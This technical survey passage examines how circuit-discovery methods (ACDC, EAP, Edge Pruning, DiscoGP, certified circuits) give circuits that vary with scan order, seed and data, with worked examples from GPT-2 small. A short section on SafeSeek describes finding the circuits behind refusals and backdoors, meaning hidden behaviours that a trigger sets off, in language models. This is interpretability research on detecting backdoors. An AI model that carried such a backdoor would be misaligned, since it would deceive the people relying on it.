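Sources disagree about ACDC's default order. The main text of the ACDC paper says that the experiments went from higher-indexed to lower-indexed heads, but the appendix on induction describes the opposite order for that task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) says that the default is increasing order. Chen, Jin and colleagues may have generalized from the induction appendix, or the released code may differ from the main text. The main text seems the better guide to what Conmy and colleagues did on their other tasks. Because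 of this disagreement, "default settings" doesn't specify the order clearly enough for someone repeating an ACDC result.

O'Neill and Bui (2024) used the ACDC code to compare ACDC with their own method in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*. They write that the order of a node's inputs, "whether reverse, random, or based on their indices", significantly affects how well ACDC identifies circuits. They give no measurement for this, so it is better read as an observation from using the tool than as a result.

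### The OR gate

Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on an OR gate, much like the toy example described earlier. Theirs is a transformer with one layer and two heads, whose outputs x and y feed into an MLP that computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They used a single prompt, on which both heads output 1, and ablated by setting signals to zero.

When ACDC removes the first head's edge, the MLP computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 0 − 1) = 1. The output hasn't changed, so ACDC leaves that edge out. Removing the second edge as well gives 1 − ReLU(1) = 0, so ACDC keeps the second edge. The resulting circuit has one head, which is always the one ACDC tested second.

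A stricter threshold would not help, because the first removal causes no error and so passes for any τ above zero. In the earlier two-token example, by contrast, a low enough threshold would have kept both edges that support "John".

The two rival methods also failed. One, which ranks heads by gradient, found neither of them. The other, which learns which parts to keep, found one, along with several parts that did not belong. Conmy and colleagues say there are many easy fixes for the OR gate, but they thought it more important to explain real language models, where it was less clear which fixes would help.

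### How the error measure affects order dependence

ACDC can run with other measures of error, and some of them make the order matter more. An obvious candidate for IOI is the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right name and the wrong one. A researcher could measure error as the distance between the pruned network's average logit difference and the full model's.

Conmy and colleagues found this unstable. During one run of an early version, the pruned network's logit difference went as high as 5.0 and as low as 1.5, compared with the 3.55 they give as a reference. If ACDC tests a head that contributes 0.5 when the logit difference is 4.5, removing the head brings the difference closer to 3.55, so ACDC removes it. If ACDC tests the same head at 3.0, removing it takes the difference further from 3.55, and with a threshold below 0.5 the head stays. The result depends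 on the logit difference at the time of the test, which Conmy and colleagues say makes runs inconsistent and adds to the dependence on order.

KL divergence has a milder form of the same problem, as edges A and B showed. It is milder partly because ACDC computes the divergence for each prompt before averaging, so an excess on one prompt cannot offset a shortfall on another, as it can with an average logit difference.

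The choice of measure also greatly affects accuracy. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separated the edges of the hand-made IOI circuit from all other edges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.869 with KL divergence and interchange ablation. Changing the measure to logit difference lowered the score to 0.589, and changing the ablation to zeros lowered it to 0.539. They give no comparable figure for changing the order, so we can't tell from the paper which choice matters most.

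### Shuffling the heads

Chen and colleagues tested order dependence by applying ACDC to the IOI task in GPT-2 small with τ = 0.00398 and shuffling the order of the heads within each layer. The layers still went from last to first, and everything else stayed fixed. They describe the runs as using different random seeds, but the seeds controlled only the order of the heads, so the experiment isolates the effect of order, unlike the comparison of 30 seeds in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*.

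| | Interchange ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in every circuit | 174 | 302 |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 608 | 6,951 |
| First row divided by second | 28.6% | 4.3% |
| Average edges per circuit | 353.4 | 2,194.7 |
| Average accuracy | 90.75% | 87.50% |

Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%, and the full model scores 100% because Chen and colleagues kept only prompts it gets right.

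With interchange ablation, about half of an average circuit (174 of 353 edges) appeared under every order tested. The other edges were each missing under at least one order, and a researcher who ran ACDC only once could not tell which edges were which.

The zero-ablation circuits are six times larger and overlap proportionately less. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) argues that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. In interchange ablation, the replacement signals come from a sentence of much the same form, so they still carry the information that this is a sentence about people giving things to each other, and the circuit only has to supply the names. With zeros, the circuit has to supply both. The two columns therefore describe searches for different things, and the difference between them does not by itself show that order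 matters more with zeros.

Chen and colleagues also shuffled heads only within each layer, which allows about 10¹⁰⁴ orders for twelve layers of twelve heads. ACDC could instead take a node's inputs from the earliest layer first, or mix the layers, but the experiment did not include either, and the effect of such larger changes is unknown.

### Common overlap and pairwise overlap

The 28.6% in the table is a common overlap, measured across all the circuits at once. The pairwise overlap between two of them can be much higher.

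Each additional run can only remove edges from the set that all circuits share, and can only add edges to the set that appear in at least one circuit. Common overlap therefore falls or stays level as runs are added, even if the search is just as stable. For example, if a search includes each of 400 edges with a probability of one half, two of its circuits will share about 100 of the 300 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 33%. After ten runs, fewer than one edge on average will be in all ten circuits, and nearly all 400 will have appeared at least once. Common overlap will then be close to zero, although any two circuits will still overlap by about 33%.

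Chen and colleagues found the same thing when they repeated a different search, which learns its circuits from random starting points. Common overlap fell from 18.5% after two runs to 0.3% after twenty.

A reader needs the number of runs to interpret the ACDC figures, but Chen and colleagues do not state it. (The twenty runs belong to the other search.) The table is enough to calculate a minimum. With interchange ablation, 434 edges appeared in some circuits but not all, and an average circuit contained 179 of them. Two circuits could contain at most 359 of these edges between them, so there must have been at least three runs. The same calculation for zero ablation gives at least four.

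If both experiments had the same number of runs, each had at least seven. Every circuit has a whole number of edges, and no smaller number of runs can produce both an average ending in .4 and one ending in .7.

These counts allow an estimate of the minimum pairwise overlap, which the paper doesn't report for these runs. Any two circuits share the 174 common edges plus some of the other 434. The overlap is lowest if those 434 are spread as evenly as possible over the runs. With seven runs and circuits of similar size, an average pair would then share about 231 edges out of 475, or 48%. With more than seven runs, the minimum is slightly higher. The same calculation gives at least 16% for zero ablation. Pairs of random edge sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 0.5% and 3.5%, respectively.

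Under interchange ablation, changing the order of the heads gives a circuit that probably shares around half or more of its edges with the previous one. This is far more overlap than chance would produce, but the circuits still differ substantially, even though a deterministic tool seems to offer a single answer.

Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence against the idea that a model has one mechanism for each task. Their repeated searches with the other method test that idea more directly. The ACDC runs fit their view, since a network with many interchangeable parts would produce this pattern. But a network with one mechanism would also produce it if each search left a different set of unnecessary edges around that mechanism, which can happen in a single pass with a test like ACDC's. Running the 174 common edges on their own would be one way to separate the two explanations. If they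 did the task about as well as the full circuits, the edges that vary with the order would appear to be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues report no such test for ACDC.

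## Circuit search by scores, learned masks and integer programming

Some circuit-search methods don't use ACDC's edge-by-edge scan. They score each edge separately, adjust all the edges together, or use an exact solver to select edges. Scan order then has little or no effect, but when two edges can replace each other, something else still determines which one stays. In practice, the circuits vary with the random seed or the example prompts instead.

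### Scoring every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of ablating each edge. Measuring that effect exactly would mean running the model again for every edge and every prompt. EAP uses a gradient instead, which is the rate at which an output measure M changes as the edge's signal changes:

score(e) = (a′ₑ − aₑ) · ∂M/∂aₑ.

Here aₑ is the edge's signal on the normal prompt and a′ₑ is its signal on the altered one. Scoring all the edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher then keeps the k edges with the highest scores.

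Each score describes one change to an otherwise intact model, so earlier removals can't affect it. The order in which edges are listed matters only if two edges tie at the cut-off.

The toy OR gate, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), shows the drawback. With both heads on, the input to ReLU is −1, so its output is zero and stays zero after a small change to x or y. Both gradients are therefore zero and EAP drops both edges, whereas ACDC would keep one. EAP's result doesn't depend on order, but the network needs at least one of those edges.

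A common refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the altered and the normal prompt. If both signals in the OR gate rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Each edge would then score one half, so neither would look useless.

EAP has no random step, but its circuits depend on the data. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the IOI prompts, which makes no difference to the task. The resulting circuits differed, and their overlap fell as k grew, even though larger circuits would overlap more by chance alone. A likely reason is that a few edges score far above the rest, while many edges further down the ranking have nearly equal scores, so a small shift changes which of them are included.

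### Selecting edges from the scores

The k highest-scoring edges may not form a connected circuit, so tools usually add a selection step, which is often greedy. The greedy step starts at the output and works backward, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that feeds a component already in the circuit. This best-improvement search can miss a valuable edge that connects to the circuit only through a weak one.

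Suppose the budget is two edges. The edge from component P to the output scores 3, and the edge from the input to P scores 2. The edge from component Q to the output scores 1, but the edge from the input to Q scores 10. Greedy selection takes the two P edges, which total 5, although the two Q edges total 11.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced the greedy step with an integer linear program, a type of problem for which a solver can find the exact optimum. Let xₑ be 1 if edge e is in the circuit and 0 if not, and let a(e) be its EAP-IG score. The solver maximizes

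Σ a(e) xₑ, subject to Σ xₑ ≤ k,

with further rules that keep the circuit connected. Every component in it except the input must receive a selected edge, and every component except the output must send one.

The program maximizes the total score, which is only a stand-in for faithfulness. To check whether faithfulness also improved, Nikankin and colleagues used two measures from a standard benchmark, both taken over a range of circuit sizes. CMD is the area between the circuit's faithfulness curve and the ideal value of 1, so lower is better. CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The table shows their validation results when only the solver changed. MCQA is a set of multiple-choice questions, and ARC-Easy is a set of easier science questions.

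| Task and model | CMD, greedy | CMD, solver | CPR, greedy | CPR, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.0411 | 0.0370 | 2.930 | 2.915 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0254 | 0.0242 | 2.255 | 2.193 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.0564 | 0.0646 | 5.441 | 5.349 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.1403 | 0.1348 | 1.242 | 1.384 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 0.1234 | 0.1253 | 1.822 | 1.824 |
| ARC-Easy, Gemma-2 | 0.0417 | 0.0477 | 1.922 | 1.920 |

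The solver did better in three of six cases on CMD and in two of six on CPR. Combined with other changes to the selection, it beat the greedy baseline in four of six cases on each measure on the test data. Nikankin and colleagues call the gains modest. In their early experiments the solver reached much higher total scores than the greedy step, so they think the scores limit the results because they don't match the edges' true importance closely enough.

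Another of their changes supports this: they recomputed the scores on ten resamples of the data and dropped edges whose scores were not reliably positive or negative. This raised CPR in all six cases with greedy selection still in place, though it worsened CMD in four. In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. An exact solver removes the greedy step but doesn't fix this instability. Nikankin and colleagues do not report how far the greedy and exact circuits overlap, so their experiment can't show how much the selection step changes which edges are selected.

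### Learning all the masks together

Edge Pruning gives each edge a mask, a number that controls how much of the edge's real signal gets through. A mask of 1 lets the real signal through, and a mask of 0 replaces it with a signal from the altered prompt. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the output close to the full model's while reducing the number of edges in use, and at the end each edge is either kept or removed.

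An OR gate has two equally good solutions, one for each edge, and the toy experiment showed that the masks' starting values determine which one gradient descent finds. A network with ten separate two-edge OR gates would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small and equally faithful circuits. Any method that looks for the smallest faithful circuit, including gradient descent, has to pick one of them.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also reports how much Edge Pruning's circuits vary between random seeds in GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues trained the masks with two error measures, KL divergence over the whole vocabulary and a task loss that counts only how well the circuit does the task. In the docstring task, the model completes the documentation of a Python function.

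| Task and error measure | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, KL divergence | 0.340 | 226 | 787 | 498.5 | 96.95% |
| IOI, task loss | 0.064 | 35 | 644 | 319.8 | 98.65% |
| Docstring, KL divergence | 0.344 | 1,570 | 5,512 | 3,427.5 | 88.25% |
| Docstring, task loss | 0.109 | 329 | 3,241 | 1,749.0 | 99.75% |

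This is seed dependence, and it is severe with the task loss. The two least similar IOI circuits can have shared at most 41 edges, although an average circuit had about 320. The task-loss circuits were more accurate than the others, so failed searches don't explain the differences. Chen and colleagues think circuits vary less between seeds with KL divergence because it makes the search preserve the model's predictions for every token, which leaves fewer edges to choose between. If so, part of the extra agreement comes from edges that have little to do with the task.

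With KL divergence, 28.7% of the IOI edges that appeared in any circuit appeared in all of them. The figure for ACDC with shuffled heads was 28.6%. The two figures may match by coincidence, since this percentage depends on the number of runs, but they are no evidence that learned masks produce more consistent circuits than a scan does.

Order may also matter here, because the seed in this kind of training often sets the order of the examples as well as the random numbers used for the masks.

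### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* traces part of the problem to the direction of the intervention. Most tools start from the clean run, in which the model processes the normal prompt, and ablate edges to see what stops working. A researcher can also start from the corrupted run, in which the model processes the altered prompt, and restore normal signals to see what starts working again. Chen and colleagues compare the two directions on three kinds of gate, and the table shows what a greedy search keeps when edges A and B feed each gate.

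| Gate | Output | Ablating from the clean run | Restoring in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | on only if A and B are both on | both edges | one edge |
| OR | on if either is on | one edge | both edges |
| ADDER | the sum of A and B | both edges | both edges |

In the clean run of an OR gate, the search drops the first edge it tests because the other edge is still on.

The reverse case is an AND gate in the corrupted run, where both signals are off at the start. Restoring A changes nothing because B is still off, so the search treats A as irrelevant and leaves its normal signal in place. Restoring B then switches the output on, so the search keeps B. If the search had started with B, it would have kept A instead.

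Each intervention works well on the gate that is difficult for the other. In the corrupted run of an OR gate, restoring either edge switches the output on. The search keeps the first edge it tests, returns that edge to its corrupted signal, and gets the same result with the second edge.

Chen and colleagues therefore changed ACDC's test to add the rises in divergence from the two runs and compare the sum with the threshold. For an OR gate, divergence does not rise in the clean run but rises a lot in the corrupted run, so the search keeps both edges. For an AND gate, the rise comes from the clean run. The search now keeps the same two edges in either scan order.

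This removes one cause of order dependence, but when edges push the output in opposite directions, different orders can still give different circuits.

In GPT-2 small, the combined test made circuits from different seeds more alike. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the average number of edges by which two circuits differed fell by 21.8 for ACDC, 89.6 for Edge Pruning and 4.7 for EAP. The maximum possible difference is 2,000 edges. Chen and colleagues report only these reductions, not the levels before and after, so the share of the variation that remains is unknown. They also base their finding that ACDC and Edge Pruning vary more than EAP on these reductions, so it is plausible but not directly measured.

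The combined circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones with the same number of edges. Removing the combined circuits from the model did more damage, as one would expect if they included backups that the ordinary circuits had missed.

Chen and colleagues also use the two interventions to label edges. An edge that appears only in the clean-run circuit is an AND edge, one that appears only in the corrupted-run circuit is an OR edge, and one that appears in both is an ADDER edge. With a greedy search, these labels can depend on the order in which edges are scanned. The clean-run search keeps only one edge of an OR gate, while the corrupted-run search keeps both, so the edge in both circuits is labeled ADDER and the other is labeled OR. Reversing the scan order swaps the two labels.

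The labels still made sense for the IOI circuit. OR gates mostly joined heads that do the same job, and AND gates mostly heads that do different jobs. But the proportion of each gate type depended heavily on the search method, so it can't show how common redundancy is.

### How much the prompts matter

An edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt even when a researcher measures it exactly. Méloux and colleagues measured every edge in GPT-2 small this way and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

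They then examined how this affects finished circuits, using EAP-IG on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In the table, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the data | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same examples with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
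| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

All three rows measure data dependence. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. The average in the first row is well below 0.8.

The choice of settings can also change the circuit, which is a separate kind of instability from order, seed or data. Changing two EAP-IG settings in the instruction-tuned Llama model reduced the overlap between circuits to 0.086 on a task that requires a later year than the one in the prompt. One circuit had 28 edges and the other had 10, with three in common.

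Wu and colleagues divide the variance into resampling, rephrasing and sample-wise parts. They think better scoring can reduce the resampling part. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at every step between the two prompts. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the edge's signal changes during that step. Circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more.

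They are less hopeful about rephrasing, because even models trained to have very few connections used different circuits for different templates. This seems to conflict with the 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, but Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement task, where Wu and colleagues found their two separate groups of circuits. Méloux and colleagues also averaged scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between templates, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts.

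Sample-wise variance concerns the faithfulness score, not the choice of edges. A circuit can be faithful on average and still score terribly on some prompts. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as

|1 − (circuit's effect ÷ full model's effect)|,

where the effect is the change in the output measure between the altered and the normal prompt. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20, although the two differ by only 0.20. Wu and colleagues conclude that this part of the variance is mostly harmless.

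### A guarantee against changes to the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a proof of stability in place of a measurement. Their method can wrap around any circuit search:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p.
2. Run the search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component ends up in the circuit.
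4. Keep a component if the votes show with high confidence that its inclusion rate is above a threshold τ. Rule it out if its exclusion rate is above τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

The guarantee covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋.

If someone changes r examples, the random deletion removes all of them with probability pʳ, and the search then runs on the same data as before. The inclusion rate can therefore move by at most 1 − pʳ. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, changing one example cannot lower an inclusion rate of 0.95 below 0.55, which is still a majority.

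Anani and colleagues prove that the majority for each certified component cannot switch sides. This is slightly weaker than their description of the certified circuit as provably unchanged. A rate could still fall from 0.95 to 0.55, and the method would then abstain on a component it had previously kept.

The guarantee covered one change to the dataset for image models and between 8 and 59 changes for GPT-2 small, but the GPT-2 small results held only with deletion rates of 95% or 99%. Each language task had 100 training prompts, so a run used an average of five prompts at the lower rate and one at the higher. The circuits still matched EAP-IG's 100% accuracy on prompts like those used to find them, with 38% to 75% fewer edges.

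The guarantee covers dependence on the data but not on scan order. If the method were wrapped around ACDC with a fixed order, ACDC would keep the same edge into an OR gate in all 1,000 runs. The method would then certify that edge as in the circuit and the other, equally good edge as out. If the order were random in each run, each edge would get about half the votes, so the method would abstain on both and the circuit would include neither.

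### Circuits for safety behaviour

Stability matters more when researchers want to use a circuit to change how a model behaves. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) look for the circuits behind a model's refusal of harmful requests and behind backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They criticize heuristic search as unstable and use learned masks instead, on two models with about 8 billion parameters each.

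Their main design trains two masks. One selects a circuit that should produce the behaviour on its own, and the other selects a remainder of the model that should lack the behaviour but otherwise work normally. This resembles using both interventions on AND and OR gates. A circuit that must work alone needs both sides of an AND gate, while a remainder that must lack the behaviour can't contain either side of an OR gate.

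Every mask also starts at the same value, which removes the random initialization that determined the outcome for the OR gate in Edge Pruning. The result could still depend on which 100 examples are used to train the masks and on their order.

Yu and colleagues test their circuits by removing them and measuring the effect on the behaviour and on general ability. These tests show that the circuits matter, but Yu and colleagues do not report how much the circuits from repeated runs overlap. They therefore criticise heuristic search without showing that SafeSeek is more stable.

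## What enumeration and repeated searches find in the same network

Repeated runs show only the circuits that a tool happens to return. In a very small network, researchers can test every possible circuit and count the acceptable ones. In a larger network, they can run a search many times and steer it away from circuits it has already found. Both approaches find many circuits for the same behaviour, and researchers disagree about whether these are different mechanisms.

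### Every circuit in a network that computes exclusive-or

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive-or. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, joined by 18 connections, which have 262,144 subsets. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and called it perfect if it made no mistakes on the validation data. They found 85 perfect circuits.

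The next step was to search for interpretations of each circuit. An interpretation assigns every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and a threshold that divides the neuron's signal into 0 and 1. It is consistent if the gates' values always match the neurons' signals. The perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a formula for exclusive-or and looking for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. To test a match, they took the value of a step on one input, inserted it into the calculation for another input, and did the same with the matching neurons. They counted the match as perfect if the formula and the network then always gave the same answer. They tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

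### What the counts include

These totals are large partly because Méloux and colleagues count a perfect circuit even if it contains a smaller perfect one, so the 85 circuits include the full network. A deletion loop that repeats until it can remove nothing more would return only some of the 85.

Many of the interpretations also differ only in name. The paper lists all 24 for one circuit in another network of the same size. In the first interpretation on the list, one neuron computes NAND (off only when both inputs are on) and another computes NOR (on only when both inputs are off). A neuron in the next layer receives both signals, and its gate could be either "OR" or "copy the NAND signal". Those gates differ only when NAND is off and NOR is on, which can't happen because both inputs would have to be on and off at once. The 24 interpretations use only six sets of thresholds, each with four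 labelings that disagree only about combinations that never occur.

The six sets of thresholds lead to different interpretations of what the neurons represent. For example, one neuron's signal is lowest when both inputs are on and highest when both are off. With a threshold of −0.003 the neuron computes NAND, and with a threshold of 0.321 it computes NOR. Each interpretation is part of a different explanation that fits the network's behaviour perfectly.

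The method also misses some interpretations, because it never assigns one gate to a group of neurons.

### Larger networks and a digit classifier

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on many networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the layers grew, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between formulas and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. Every network in which the search found a circuit interpretation had more than one. These counts are lower bounds, because the researchers tested only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network.

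A network that computes a single gate has a lot of spare capacity, which may explain part of this growth. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, though it did not fall significantly further after four gates. A language model uses the same components for many tasks, so the growth in these single-task networks is a poor guide to how many circuits a large model contains. Training to a lower error did not reduce the number of circuits.

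They also trained a network on a more practical task, telling handwritten zeros from ones. Its layers had 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons. They enumerated the circuits in the narrow part at the end and found 3,209 that worked. Attaching any of these to the intact first part gives a working circuit for the whole classifier, so the classifier has at least 3,209. These circuits can differ in only 21 of about 117,000 connections, so although they show that exact uniqueness fails in a larger network, they are not evidence that the network has very different circuits.

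### Every subset of twelve neurons

Enumeration is also possible in a language model if researchers first narrow down the candidates. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons at a time and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. The model was given two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, which requires getting from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' signals from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is into a run on the two-step question. This usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar", or the equivalent for other questions, while copying the signals of 12 random neurons never did.

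Often a few of the 12 neurons were enough to change the answer. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it for 3 of the 10 questions on which the full group worked in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B, and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

Whether separate groups of neurons can each change an answer seems to depend on how confident the model was. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so when the right answer has only a small lead, two separate groups can each be enough to overturn it. Separate groups existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the lead was below 4 (in the model's raw scores), but for only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact split is tentative. Still, a group of neurons can look unique or replaceable depending on how large an effect the test requires. These groups can change an answer, but nobody has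 shown that they can produce one alone, so they are not circuits in the usual sense.

### Two IOI circuits with little in common

Chen and colleagues, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched GPT-2 small for circuits that differ from each other. They used a learned-mask method called DiscoGP and added a penalty for reusing edges. The search minimizes

L = L_fidelity + λₛ L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λₒ L_overlap,

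where each λ sets the weight of a term. The fidelity term rewards a circuit for doing the task with every other edge set to zero, and the sparsity term rewards it for using few edges. The completeness term rewards it if the rest of the model fails at the task. The overlap term penalizes edges that belong to a circuit the search has already found.

For the IOI task, this produced two circuits with perfect accuracy:

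| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Two runs without the penalty overlapped by 18.5%. Chen and colleagues call the 4.1% close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. On eight other language tasks, the penalized search found pairs of circuits that overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, all with at least 91% accuracy.

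The two IOI circuits overlap more when we compare components instead of edges, at 64.2%. But each circuit uses about 70% of the components, so random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also found that the level of description matters. Circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of a task, but they were largely the same for different tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

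The bottom row of the table is evidence against A and B being independent. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in the model. If B were a complete alternative, the model should still be able to do the task, but its accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing. Either some of the 96 shared edges are vital, or other parts of the model interfere with B once A is gone. The first explanation is plausible because the completeness term rewards every circuit for including edges that the rest of the model cannot do without.

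### Twenty searches

Chen and colleagues also ran the IOI search 20 times from random starts, and another 20 times with the overlap penalty.

| | Random starts only | With overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average edges per circuit | 987 | 928.5 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Edges in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |

They conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core. But the number of edges shared by all runs falls as runs are added, so it is better to compare the counts with chance. Twenty random selections of about 987 edges would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and together they would cover about 15,000 edges. The real circuits share 20 edges and together cover less than half as many as the random selections would. They vary a great deal but draw on a limited part of the network and share a small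 core.

With the penalty, the set of shared edges stopped shrinking at 11 after the sixteenth run. Those 11 edges alone reach over 90% accuracy.

### The three-edge core

Eleven edges have only 2,048 subsets, so Chen and colleagues could search them exhaustively for the most compact circuit that still does the task. They found one with just three edges, which form a chain:

1. from the input to the first MLP;
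2. from that MLP to the value input of head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero);
3. from head 10.7 to the output.

This chain reaches 86.7% accuracy with every other edge set to zero. That is surprising because *Interpretability in the Wild* classified head 10.7 as a negative head, meaning that it lowers the correct name's score in the intact model. A head's effect in a tiny circuit may therefore be a poor guide to its normal effect.

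They also removed the core edges from the full model, leaving everything else in place:

| Core edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Edge 1 | 99.9% |
| Edge 2 | 99.9% |
| Edge 3 | 99.8% |
| Edges 1 and 2 | 31.3% |
| Edges 1 and 3 | 31.4% |
| Edges 2 and 3 | 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Suppose a deletion loop requires 95% accuracy and tests these three edges before any others. It removes whichever edge it tests first, because accuracy stays at 99.8% or higher. It then keeps the other two, because removing either one would lower accuracy to about 31%. The three possible results each omit an edge that the other two include. Scoring each edge separately would not help, since all three would look almost worthless.

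Shuffling the heads within each layer, as in the ACDC experiment on order, would not reveal this problem. ACDC works backwards from the output, so it always tests edge 3 before edge 2, and edge 2 before edge 1. (It also measures divergence instead of accuracy, and it would have removed many other edges by the time it reached edge 1, so its actual result could differ from this example.)

The large drop in the table is also odd, because one cut is enough to stop a signal from travelling along a chain, and a second cut should make no difference to the chain itself. The drop must come through other routes. For example, when edges 2 and 3 are both missing, head 10.7 can still affect the output through later components, but without its usual signal from the first MLP.

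Chen and colleagues argue that no single one of the three edges is indispensable, and the table supports that. It is less clear whether the model can do without the whole core. When they prohibited all three edges during the search, DiscoGP found no IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It succeeded only when they split the task into sentences where the answer is the first of the two names introduced and sentences where it is the second. The split makes the task easier, because a circuit could favour one position without working out which name is repeated. The evidence therefore suggests that circuits for the full task need at least some of the core, although a failed search cannot prove it.

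### An argument that there should be many circuits

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If each edge adds a certain amount to the model's output, a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions, and very different sets of edges can add up to the same total.

Suppose six edges add 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points to the right answer's lead, and a circuit needs a lead of at least 7. The pairs {1, 6}, {2, 5} and {3, 4} all reach exactly 7 and share no edges. A deletion loop that tests the weakest edges first removes 1, 2, 3 and 4, and returns {5, 6}. One that tests the strongest first removes 6, 5 and 3, and returns {1, 2, 4}. These two circuits share no edges, even though no edge is a backup that switches on when another is removed.

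The general argument counts circuits and possible outputs:

1. Take all circuits with s edges from a network of E edges. There are "E choose s" of them.
2. Record each circuit's effect on every relevant score for every test prompt, as a list of D numbers. If no edge contributes more than B to any score, each number lies between −sB and sB.
3. Divide this range into intervals of width δ, so that the possible lists fall into at most (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ boxes.
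4. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must share a box, so their effects differ by at most δ on every score.
5. If some box contains enough circuits, they cannot all overlap heavily, so at least two of them have few edges in common.

The argument assumes that edges add to a running total, with no normalization between layers, and that their effects on the output are close to linear. It also assumes that the full model scores its answer far enough above the alternatives that small changes do not alter it.

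These assumptions are strong. The ablation table suggests that effects do not add up, since removing a third core edge changes almost nothing once two are gone. Two circuits in the same box agree with each other, but the counting argument does not show that they agree with the full model. Chen and colleagues assume that they do.

The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof treats each attention head and MLP as one edge, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small and fewer than 10⁴⁶ circuits of any one size. With one score for each of 100 prompts and only three intervals per score, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ boxes, more than the number of circuits. A finer graph has far more circuits, but every added prompt also multiplies the number of boxes. The argument makes it plausible that different circuits can give the same answers, but it does not prove that GPT-2 contains such circuits, for which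 the experiments are better evidence.

### One mechanism or several

Chen and colleagues interpret their circuits as competing mechanisms that are all present when the model runs normally. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines a different set of circuits and argues instead that circuits can look different while carrying out the same computation. The two papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu.

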